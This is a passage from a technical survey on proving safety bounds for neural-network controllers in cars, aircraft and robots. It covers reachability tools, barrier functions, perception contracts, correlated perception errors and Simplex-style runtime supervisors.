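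In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the stated conditions exactly, and they recomputed the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output broke the limit only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise a tool that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since the standard software also rounds.

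An engineer can avoid most such disputes by proving a stricter limit than the machine needs. If rounding can change a commanded acceleration by at most 0.01, a proof with a margin of 0.02 remains valid. The engineer still has to establish the 0.01 bound, and small errors can matter more when each output affects the next input.

### Following the loop forward

ARCH-COMP, another annual competition, tests tools that analyse the whole closed loop, including the machine's motion. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe how four tools performed on 12 problems, including adaptive cruise control.

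In the cruise problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the rear car. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the car's speed, the gap, the difference in speed between the cars, a target speed of 30 metres per second and a desired time gap of 1.4 seconds. It then outputs a commanded acceleration c. Both cars respond according to

rate of change of a = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where a is the actual acceleration and v is the speed. The acceleration moves towards the commanded value with a delay of about half a second, and the last term represents air resistance.

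At the start, the gap is between 79 and 100 metres. The front car travels at 32 to 32.2 metres per second and the rear car at 30 to 30.2. The front car then receives a constant command to brake at 2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the gap must always be at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed. This minimum is about 52 metres at the start.

A simulation would pick one starting gap and one pair of speeds. A reachability tool starts with all of them at once and repeats three steps:

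1. It bounds the commands that the network could give from any state in the current set.
2. It computes where the cars could be during the next 0.1 seconds under any of those commands, using the equations of motion.
3. It compares the smallest possible gap with the largest gap that the specification could require, and takes the set of states at the end of the interval as its new starting set.

At first the front car pulls away at 1.8 to 2.2 metres per second, so after 0.1 seconds the gap is between about 79.2 and 100.2 metres. The tool repeats the calculation 50 times to cover five seconds. If every comparison succeeds, the bound holds for every starting state in the original set, because each computed set contains every state the cars could be in.

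### Why errors grow with time

Each computed set usually includes some states that the cars could never reach. The next step starts from those states too, so the errors can accumulate.

A simple controller shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller moves the car by u = −0.5x. The new position is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so the error halves every time. A tool that uses plain intervals starts with x between −1 and 1 and computes that u is between −0.5 and 0.5. It then adds the two ranges, which puts the new x between −1.5 and 1.5. This treats x and u as independent, even though the controller steers left only when the car is too far right. After ten steps, the car is within 0.001 of the centre, but the computed range extends to about 58 on either side.

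The shape of the set can also cause errors. Suppose the motion rotates a square of possible states by 45 degrees at each step. If the tool can store only upright squares, it has to draw a larger one around the rotated square each time, with sides about 1.41 times as long. After eight steps, the true square has made a full turn back to where it began, but the computed one is 16 times as wide.

The competing tools use more flexible descriptions. A zonotope is a symmetric shape with parallel opposite faces, and it can represent a rotated square exactly. A Taylor model describes a state by a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that covers the remaining error. With such descriptions, a tool can track the dependence of u on x and so compute 0.5x in the lane example.

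Tools can also divide the starting set into smaller ones, as branch and bound does. CROWN-Reach divided it into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour to prove that a drone would settle at a certain altitude. CORA proved the same property in 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove it only after reducing the range of starting positions and speeds to a hundredth of its original width.

Even so, the errors sometimes grow too large to prove the bound. In a spacecraft docking problem, CORA's simulations looked stable for the full 40 seconds, but its computed set grew until it was useless, and no tool proved the speed limit for the whole starting set. Mitsch writes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that over-approximation in practice limits such guarantees to a few seconds at most. Some of the ARCH-COMP proofs cover 10 or 20 seconds, which is still short compared with a journey of several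 hours.

### What the tools proved about cruise control

All four tools proved the cruise specification, and the slowest took just over three seconds:

| Tool | Main descriptions of sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| immrax | intervals with linear bounds | 0.12 s |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes and Taylor models | 0.49 s |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds and Taylor models | 2.92 s |
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved edges | 3.18 s |

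The result for immrax is not quite comparable, because immrax assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. This simplification can change the answer. In a pendulum-balancing problem, immrax found that the controller broke its specification, while the other three tools proved that it met the specification with commands at fixed intervals.

The cruise specification is also undemanding. By a rough calculation, the rear car would meet it without braking at all. In the five seconds, the front car travels about 139 metres and slows to 23 metres per second. A rear car holding a steady 30.2 metres per second would travel 151 metres, so the gap would shrink from 79 metres to about 67 in the worst case, still well above the required 52. If the rear car kept that speed, it would hit the front one about five seconds later, though the network may well brake in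 time.

The proof also leaves out most of what makes driving difficult. The network receives exact distances and speeds, so the result does not cover errors in cameras or other sensors. Both cars stay in one lane, with no steering and no other traffic that could cut in. The front car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, a quarter of the rate assumed in the earlier examples.

Controllers in the 2026 competition had no more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Verifiers can sometimes analyse far larger networks in isolation. In a control loop, each command influences all later ones, and frequent commands give errors more chances to build up.

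### Bounds without a time limit

An invariant avoids these growing errors because the tool does not have to compute the motion forward in time. The proof of the Pentium's division showed that each step keeps the remainder within a fixed range, and the same kind of argument works for moving machines.

A barrier function assigns a number h to every state of the machine. It must meet three conditions: h is zero or positive at the start, h is negative in every unsafe state, and h never decreases while it is close to zero as the machine moves. To reach an unsafe state, h would have to fall below zero, which the last condition rules out. The bound therefore holds for as long as the machine runs.

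Suppose the front car drives at constant speed and the rear car can brake at b. Let g be the gap and w the speed at which it is closing. A suitable function is

h = 2bg − w²

If the rear car is about to hit the front one at any closing speed, g is zero and h is negative. During full braking, g falls at the rate w and w falls at the rate b, so h changes at the rate −2bw + 2bw = 0 and stays constant. With b = 5 metres per second squared and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, h is zero or more if the gap is at least 10 metres, the smallest gap in which the rear car can slow to the front car's speed.

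For more complicated machines, researchers can train a second neural network as the barrier function. They then have to prove that it meets the conditions in every state, including those that never came up in training. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 problems of this kind, for machines with two to six state variables. Each network to be checked combined the barrier function with the controller and the equations of motion. Another set of problems used a small neural network in place of a drone's equations of motion, so a proof applies only to that approximation.

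### Combining a theorem prover with a network verifier

Teuber and colleagues prove bounds that hold for unlimited time by dividing the work between two kinds of software. They use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to reason about a hybrid system, in which a controller makes decisions at separate moments and physical motion continues in between. They describe a control envelope rather than the network itself. The envelope lists the accelerations that are safe in each state, and they prove that a car that always stays within it never collides.

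For cruise control, the envelope always permits full braking. It permits another acceleration a only if h will still be positive when the controller next runs, T seconds later:

2b(g − wT − ½aT²) > (w + aT)²

A further condition prevents a collision during the interval. With the numbers above and T = 0.1 seconds, a car 12 metres behind the one in front may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. At 10.5 metres, it must brake at about 2.5 metres per second squared or more.

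A network verifier then checks that the network's output lies within the envelope for every state where h ≥ 0. It only has to consider one decision, because the theorem prover has already shown that a safe decision leads to another state where a safe decision exists. Together, the two results prove the bound for the network and the modelled cars over any length of time. Prebet and colleagues checked their highway-driving networks against a proved condition in the same way.

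Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the envelope's condition contains squares. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate each curve with straight pieces and give the resulting problems to the verifier nnenum. If nnenum reports a counterexample, their own software checks whether the original condition also fails there. This check is manageable because a ReLU network is linear in any region where no neuron switches on or off. For the cruise controllers, their software took 47 to 300 seconds to either prove safety or list every region of failure.

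They also analysed eight 270-neuron networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft in level flight. They proved two safe under the model and found thousands of unsafe regions in each of the other six. In one case, the pilot has already received advice to climb when the network recommends a descent, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. The researchers also trained a network to steer an airship. It performed very well in simulation, but the proof failed over large parts of its range because of unlikely gusts of wind.

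These results are strong for small networks, but they have two limitations. The cruise proof sets maximum braking to 100, which would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the unit is metres per second squared, so the example demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about a real car. The guarantee also depends on nnenum, a large program that lacks the small trusted core of a theorem prover. In VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers counted 58 answers from a later version of nnenum as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

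### Controllers that round their numbers

Even a correct proof that a system is safe for unlimited time may not hold once numbers are rounded. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, illustrate this with a robot that moves towards a wall and can choose a new speed v every T seconds. Any speed with Tv ≤ p is safe, where p is the robot's distance from the wall when it chooses. The robot never hits the wall in exact arithmetic, but it can when the arithmetic is rounded.

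Now suppose that rounding can change v by up to δ. When the robot is touching the wall, the only safe speed is zero, and any positive error causes a collision. Stopping earlier does not help, because the robot may creep forward at every step until it reaches the wall. Letting the robot reverse solves this. It can then choose any speed v with T(v + δ) ≤ p, which forces it to back away when it gets too close, at a speed of at least δ if it is touching the wall.

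The cruise envelope from 2024 had a similar weakness. It allowed the car to wait until only full braking would prevent a collision, so braking even slightly less than commanded could break the bound. Teuber and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the controller chooses an acceleration and an opponent then adds the worst permitted error. They revised the envelope so that the controller can always win, and proved that a network with 256 ReLU neurons stays within it when the actual acceleration differs from the commanded one by up to 1.0. The network check took 9.3 minutes, versus 2 minutes for the original envelope without errors.

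They then used another tool to convert the network to fixed-point arithmetic, a simple way of storing numbers that suits small, cheap chips. The tool chose enough digits to keep the rounding error below 1.0. Such a proof can also make the controller faster. For the robot near the wall, a 32-bit version of a simple controller took 68 processor cycles. The proof still held with errors in speed of up to 0.25, so the researchers could use 17 bits or fewer, which reduced the time to 30 cycles.

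The same method can cover brakes that respond inaccurately or a distance sensor with a known maximum error. Software can calculate the largest rounding error from the program, but engineers have to measure the errors of brakes and sensors.

### Learned policies for robots

Roboticists call the learned function that turns a robot's observations into actions its policy. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, that the complexity which makes robots capable enough to work as household assistants also makes it harder to have confidence in them. The controllers in ARCH-COMP have at most 12 inputs, whereas a policy that takes in a single small colour image has thousands.

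Researchers can train policies to be easier to verify. An ARCH-COMP problem tests this with a simulated robot that has six seconds to reach a goal without touching a square obstacle. Researchers trained two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They trained one in the usual way, on individual states, and the other on sets of nearby states, so that training also favoured a predictable response to small differences.

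CORA took 412 seconds to verify the conventionally trained network and 2.3 seconds to verify the other. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, respectively. JuliaReach could not verify the conventional network but verified the other in 7.6 seconds. The model of the robot and its surroundings was the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the training.

Mitsch proposes using the proof during training. A control envelope can show how close an action comes to making a collision unavoidable, well before any collision happens. If the training program rewards actions that leave a larger margin, the policy should learn to stay within the envelope, and a verifier can then check whether it does. Engineers can use any counterexamples to decide where to train further.

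This kind of proof works when engineers can specify the envelope. For the simulated robot, the obstacle never moves and the policy receives the robot's exact position, so the unsafe states are easy to describe. For a robot in a kitchen, engineers would also need to specify limits on how people and objects move, and on how accurately the robot can locate them.

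## Bounding the errors of cameras and other perception

The networks in the cruise-control proofs receive the exact gap and speeds. A real car has to estimate them from camera images, radar echoes or laser measurements, using perception software. The proofs carry over to a real car only if someone can bound the errors in those estimates.

### Why "detects every pedestrian" is not a theorem

A computer receives an image as an array of numbers. A theorem about detecting pedestrians needs a formula for which arrays show one, and nobody has such a formula. It would have to include a child half hidden by a parked van and exclude a person on a poster. Anyone who had it could use it as the detector instead of a network. Even a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions, but that number alone doesn't prevent a proof, since proofs about multiplier circuits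 also cover more cases than anyone could test.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, discuss the requirement that a network recognise every image of a car 5 metres ahead. This has no clear mathematical form, because the pixels depend on the look of that car, the weather and everything else on the road. Proofs about vehicles usually avoid the problem by assuming that the machine already knows where all the relevant obstacles are, at least to within some error, as Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) observe in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*.

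### What robustness proofs cover

A neural network is robust at an image that a person has labelled if it gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. This useful property is exactly defined, and bound propagation can often prove it. With ε set to 2 brightness levels out of 255, the proof covers a huge number of images, but a person could hardly tell any of them from the original.

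Fog changes pixels far more than that. Suppose half the light from a scene gets through and the fog itself has a brightness of 200. A dark coat with a brightness of 40 then appears as 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 200 = 120, a change of 80 levels. Raising ε to 80 would not help, because if the road behind the coat has a brightness of 120, changes of that size could turn both the same grey, and no detector could then find the person. Engineers can instead prove robustness to a particular formula for fog, but the result holds only for that formula and the images they started from.

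An unfamiliar object, such as an overturned trailer, may not be close to any labelled image, in which case the proofs do not cover it. Robustness also guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, so a network that misses a pedestrian in the original image can miss the same pedestrian in every nearby image and still be robust. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar objection about aircraft on a runway, where small random changes to pixels do not represent different lighting or skid marks.

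### Perception contracts

One way round the problem is to specify the estimate instead of the image. Nobody can define lane markings by the colours of pixels, but "the estimated distance from the lane centre is within 10 centimetres of the true distance" is easy to write. A perception contract is a limit of this kind, on which the rest of the proof may rely. It assigns to each true state s a set M(s) of acceptable estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

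- **Conformance.** In every state and every condition that the contract covers, the estimate that perception produces lies in M(s).
- **Correctness.** If the estimates always lie in M(s), the controller keeps the machine within its safe invariant.

Correctness is an ordinary proof about a controller. In the earlier example of two cars at 30 metres per second, the safe gap was 39 metres. Suppose the contract allows an error of 2 metres in the gap and 1 metre per second in the front car's speed. When the estimated speed is 30 metres per second, the front car may be travelling at 29, which makes its stopping distance almost 4 metres shorter than the formula predicts. To allow for both errors, the controller has to keep a measured gap of about 45 metres. Tools for this half of the problem are improving. For example, the method in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via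 Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) verifies controllers whose estimates have a bounded error, and gives tighter results than earlier tools.

Checking that a perception system conforms to its contract is harder. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), explains that a network verifier cannot do this, because the contract refers to the true distance and the network receives only an image. Engineers have to compare estimates with the truth in simulations or in trials with better instruments. They can make the contract easier to meet by letting the permitted error vary with distance, for instance 1 metre at a gap of 20 metres and 5 metres at a gap of 80, as long as the correctness proof still succeeds.

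Contracts can also help engineers find the conditions in which a machine is safe. The engineers start with a wide range of conditions, try to construct a contract that meets both requirements, and narrow the range if they fail. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies this approach to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. It finds that a low sun could make vision-based control unsafe.

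In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested what happens when conformance is imperfect. A moving car does not know the true state, so their software uses the contract in reverse, working out which true states could have produced a given estimate and acting on the most dangerous one. If the estimated gap is 40 metres but the true gap could be anywhere from 34 to 43, the car drives as if the gap were 34. They proved that the car stays safe if the candidate states always include the true one and any action that is safe in the most dangerous candidate is also safe in the others.

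The 54 car-following scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With two standard networks processing the camera images, it hit the car ahead or left its lane in 45 of them, and the nine safe runs were all under clear skies. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened journeys by an average of 2.8 percent.

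The other 12 remained unsafe because the true state was sometimes not among the candidates. Miao and colleagues had learned the reverse contract from 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, and it held for 91.2 percent of their test data, but the theorem requires 100 percent. Safety also depended on the controller. With the correction, one of the three controllers was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios, while another failed in nine. Engineers therefore cannot tell from a conformance rate alone how safe the car will be.

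### Error limits from recorded data

Engineers often set the limit in a contract from recordings. They drive with a more accurate instrument alongside the camera, calculate the error in each frame, and choose a limit that all but a small fraction of the errors stay below. They then allow for the limited size of the sample, for example with conformal prediction. This works for a network of any size because it doesn't require analysing the network's weights.

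*VISION-SLS* (2026) describes a method that calibrates an error limit for each state and plans the route and the controller together, so that a robot can favour places where its perception is more accurate. On a benchmark with a one-tenth-scale race car that uses laser sensing, the method achieved 100 percent safety, compared with 93 percent reported for an earlier method. The method's guarantee depends on the error limit being valid.

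A limit on perception error may be invalid if the recordings used to set it differ from what the machine later encounters, as when Volvo had recordings of moose but its cars met kangaroos. Mitra and colleagues point out that labelled data are plentiful in simulation but expensive to collect in the real world, and that the simulator may not match the place where the machine will work.

Even an error limit based on representative recordings can fail consistently in some conditions. Suppose the error is below half a metre in 990 of 1,000 frames and 5 metres in the other 10, all taken facing a low sun. A limit of half a metre holds in 99 percent of the frames, but it fails in every frame when the car drives towards a low sun.

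### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Another approach keeps the perception network in the proof and replaces the camera with a second network. Katz and colleagues trained this second network to generate the image a camera would capture from a given position. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a competing network cannot distinguish from the training images.

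Their example was a small network that helps an aircraft taxi along a runway. It reads an 8-by-16 image from a camera on the wing and estimates the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. A rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The generator takes the true p and θ, plus two numbers that account for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. Joining the generator to the perception network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which existing tools can verify. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into small cells, bounded the steering in each and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards the centre.

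The theorem covers only images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. To check its coverage, they used a verifier to find the closest match the generator could produce for each training image they tested. A close match shows that the generator has learned the training set, but not that it can produce images of the same runway covered in snow.

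The latest work on this approach, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett's *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), covers emergency braking by a car that approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. The car reads a 32-by-32-pixel image 20 times a second. Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 cells undecided using a generator of grey images. With the same generator, Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a crash from at least one starting point in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours of computing on graphics processors.

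Many of these cells barely test perception. The modelled car slows at 2.5 metres per second squared even when the network commands no braking, and at 7.9 under full braking. By a rough calculation, in about 39 percent of the grid the car would stop in time whatever the camera showed, and in about 32 percent it could not stop in time even with perfect vision. Perception can change the outcome only in the remaining 30 percent or so, and the proof covers most of that.

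Akinwande and colleagues also built a new kind of generator for colour images. Its extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, so engineers can see which conditions a proof covers. The generator has about 29,000 weights, compared with 3.9 million in the earlier colour generator, and it reproduced unseen images more faithfully. They proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. They had not yet analysed most of the rest.

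To make the colour problem manageable, they replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one. In a comparison limited to about 10 hours of computing, they verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with the original, but the original's average error in distance was less than half the simpler network's. Engineers may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

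The main weakness is still the link to a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators on simulated images, and no theorem relates the generators to the camera they replace. Their model also lets the conditions change independently at every step, so the light may jump from noon to dusk and back within a tenth of a second. Covering such impossible sequences makes the analysis more conservative than necessary.

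If the surroundings are simple enough, engineers can calculate the image from the geometry of the scene and the camera instead of learning it. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that did this for artificial road scenes with up to 800 triangle edges. The largest scene took about an hour, and a city street would need far more detail.

### Replacing perception with a table of its errors

Contracts and generators give worst-case bounds. If engineers can accept a small probability of failure, they can instead model the camera and network as a table of how often perception makes each mistake. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that Boeing developed for an experimental taxiing system. TaxiNet's inputs are 360-by-200-pixel colour images, far larger than those in the generator study.

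Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the aircraft's headings into three groups and its positions into five. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers. For headings, the counts were:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When an aircraft is heading straight, for example, TaxiNet has a 30 percent chance of classifying its heading as left. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, then used the tool PRISM to calculate the aircraft's chance of leaving the taxiway or turning more than 35 degrees off course.

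For example, an aircraft may be on the centreline and heading straight when TaxiNet reports its position correctly but its heading as left. The controller steers right, so the aircraft moves right of the centreline and points right. If TaxiNet again reports that it is on the centreline and heading left, the controller steers right again and the aircraft turns past the limit. In the table, the first mistake has a probability of about 26 percent and the second 3.6 percent, so the sequence has a probability of about 0.9 percent. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such sequences.

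The size of the network doesn't affect this calculation, but the quality of the table does. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the table gives that mistake a probability of zero. However, a sample of this size could easily miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 images. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated ranges that allow for the limited data, but could do so for only four steps of taxiing within two hours of computing.

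The calculation also multiplies the probabilities of successive mistakes, which assumes that each image is drawn independently from the same collection. If a skid mark caused the first mistake, it may still be in view a moment later and cause the second.

### Errors that come together

Suppose a proof needs the gap to within 2 metres, and recordings show that the error exceeds 2 metres in 1 frame in 1,000. At ten frames a second, the next ten frames cover one second of driving. The chance of trouble in that second depends on how the errors cluster:

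| | Independent errors | Each bad frame has a 90% chance of another after it | All ten frames good or bad together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one bad frame | 1.0% | 0.19% | 0.1% |
| All ten frames bad | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.04% | 0.1% |

If errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad frame is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 percent, and the chance that all ten are bad is 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. If a dirty lens makes all ten frames good or bad together, both chances are 1 in 1,000.

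If a single bad frame is enough to break the bound, assuming that errors are independent is the cautious choice. But many designs tolerate isolated errors, for example by braking if any of the last ten frames shows a dangerous gap. Such a car fails to brake only when all ten frames are wrong. If each frame has a 0.1 percent chance of error, assuming independence could underestimate the risk of this failure by a factor of up to 10²⁷. However the errors cluster, the chance of at least one bad frame in ten is at most 1 percent, and the chance that all ten are bad is at most 0.1 percent.

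At 10 frames per second, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 amounts to 36 bad frames an hour. They might do no harm if they were scattered singly, but if they were consecutive they would last 3.6 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 108 metres.

Perception errors tend to cluster. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) expects overestimates of distance to be positively correlated in neighbouring frames. In simulations of a car following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the front car more often reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75 percent. The length of the intervals without a detection mattered much more than the detection rate.

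Clustered failures can also undermine a safety check. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a version of the taxiing system that rejects a suspicious image and takes another. About 18 percent of images fail the check, and their model treats the failures as independent, so it gives ten in a row a probability of about 1 in 30 million. If glare from a wet taxiway causes the first failure, the next nine images may well fail for the same reason.

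One remedy is to make a separate table for each lasting condition. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91 percent of the bright images but only 54 percent of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that an aircraft starting in a good position would stray too far from the centreline within 40 steps:

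| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn afresh at each step | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single table for all the images, as if day and night alternated at random from one step to the next. Its result of 31 percent is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. With separate tables, an operator could see that restricting the system to bright light would remove most of the risk.

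Watson and colleagues also derived a bound on the chance of failure when conditions change in an unknown order. Suppose that in each 20-step period, bright or dark, the aircraft fails with probability at most ε from any acceptable distribution of starting positions, and that if it has not failed, it ends the period with an acceptable distribution. The chance of failure over k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This is an invariant argument like the ones for cars and dividers, applied to probabilities.

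Separate tables do not remove all the correlation, because the model still draws each dark image independently of the last. *The missing link* (2021) addresses this by making claims about sequences of errors. In its example, a car is waiting to turn left across traffic. If perception misplaces an oncoming vehicle in several successive frames, the car may misjudge that vehicle's speed and turn into its path. Rain or snow can cause these repeated errors, so the rule that relates single-frame errors to dangerous sequences must differ between wet and dry weather.

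A contract can also limit runs of errors, much like the limit on missing measurements that Li and colleagues cite. For example, an engineer could assume that the gap error never exceeds 2 metres for more than three frames in a row. At ten frames a second, such a run delays the car's response by at most 0.3 seconds. Raising the response time in the following-distance formula from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds increases the safe gap from 39 metres to about 52, plus the usual allowance for errors in the good frames. Once the controller starts braking, it also has to keep braking through any bad frames. The engineer then needs to know how often more than three bad frames occur in a row, which requires recordings of continuous driving rather than separate images.

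## Enforcing the bound while the machine runs

A network that drives from camera images is usually far too large for the closed-loop proofs described earlier. Engineers can instead add a supervisor that overrides the network before it can make a violation unavoidable, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The proof then covers only the supervisor, which may need only a few lines of arithmetic. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority, not making the controller verifiable.

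### One cycle of supervision

A supervisor consists of a runtime monitor and a fallback controller simple enough to verify. Many times a second, the learned planner proposes an action, and the monitor works out where that action could lead and whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe afterward. If so, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, give the example of a car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle. At least once every T seconds, its controller chooses between accelerating at A and braking at B. A disturbance, such as a slope, can add up to D to the car's acceleration. The car may accelerate only if

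gap > vT + ½(A + D)T² + (v + (A + D)T)² / (2(B − D))

where v is its present speed. This is the cruise-control envelope from earlier, with a stationary obstacle and an allowance for the disturbance. Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second, with T = 0.1 seconds and A = 2, B = 6 and D = 1 metre per second squared. It then needs a gap of more than 11.6 metres to accelerate, and 10 metres to stop if it brakes at once. With a gap of 11 metres the car can still stop, but after another 0.1 seconds of acceleration it might not be able to, so the monitor rejects the proposal.

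The condition does not depend on the network's weights, so the manufacturer can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

### Why every step is safe

A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the machine safe from there indefinitely. The machine starts in a recoverable state, such as parked. At each step, the monitor accepts the planner's proposal only if the next state will be recoverable. If it rejects the proposal, the fallback acts, which also leads to a recoverable state. By induction, the machine is always in a recoverable state.

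*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind. It assumes that the monitor never approves an unsafe action and that the fallback always has a safe one available. Whether these assumptions hold in a real machine depends on sensing, timing and whether a safe state is within reach.

The monitor needs correct measurements, so it has the same perception problem as the planner. Bansal and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the supervisor its own obstacle detector, which groups the measurements from a laser scanner by their geometry. The detector is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. The guarantee therefore covers low obstacles only at short range, which limits the car's speed. If it covers an obstacle only within 40 metres, and the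 car brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, the car can drive at no more than about 64 kilometres per hour and still stop in time. The guarantee also assumes that the scanner and brakes work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, by Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), a small neural network balanced a rod upright on a rotating arm and had to issue a command every 4 milliseconds. The monitor's safety calculation took less than half a microsecond, but the slowest of 10,000 complete cycles, including the network, took 3.98 milliseconds, leaving 0.02 milliseconds to spare. If the network misses its deadline, the monitor can switch to the fallback. The researchers also ran the network and the supervisor in isolated parts of the same chip, so that a crash or cyberattack affecting one would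 not reach the other.

However, the monitor built by Nesti and colleagues checked only whether the rod's current state was recoverable. They acknowledge that a bad command could make the rod unrecoverable before the next check, so a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead. They omitted the prediction because it would have taken extra time, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their tests.

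### Switching to a simpler controller

The balancing rod uses the Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha, in which a monitor switches between a high-performance controller and a simpler, safer one. Nesti and colleagues describe the rod and arm by a vector x of two angles and two angular speeds. They approximate the recoverable region by an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, where P is a matrix calculated in advance. The safer controller takes over when x leaves the ellipsoid and keeps control until xᵀPx falls below 0.1, because with a single threshold the two controllers might alternate rapidly.

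When the researchers gave the rod a strong push, it started to lose its balance under the network's control, and the fallback took over and restored it. They also simulated many states on the edge of the ellipsoid, varying the model's parameters by 5 percent, and the fallback recovered from all of them. They point out that such sampling cannot guarantee recovery from every state on the edge.

In a second experiment, a network drove a rover along a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the supervisor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. The researchers chose the distances for slowing and stopping by experiment because the wheels slid on the floor. They made the zones at the sides smaller than those in front because larger ones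 would have caused many needless stops in a corridor about two metres wide. The smaller side zones worked at the network's normal top speed of 1 metre per second, but the tests at the rover's full speed of 3 metres per second covered only obstacles in front.

### Shields and filters

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, using a numerical reward. A shield removes unsafe actions from the controller's choices during and after training. In the braking example, the controller could choose any action when the gap was 15 metres but had to brake when it was 11. Fulton and Platzer describe an algorithm that takes these restrictions from a machine-checked proof. The controller never reaches an unsafe state as long as the equations of motion are accurate.

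When the equations turn out to be wrong, the algorithm lifts its restrictions on the learner, because the list of safe actions is no longer reliable. A refined version also rewards the learner for returning to conditions in which the equations predict the motion well. In experiments, this quickly brought the learner back to states known to be safe, but the safety guarantee does not cover the time before it returns. For a car on a public road, braking would often be better than allowing every action.

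A control barrier function filter adjusts the proposed action instead of rejecting it. It uses a barrier function h, which is negative in every unsafe state, and requires

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

for some positive number α. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it can never become negative. For a car approaching another that drives at constant speed, the earlier barrier function was h = 2bg − w², where b is the available braking, g the gap and w the closing speed. If the rear car accelerates at a, the rate of change of h is −2w(a + b), and the requirement becomes

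a ≤ αh/(2w) − b

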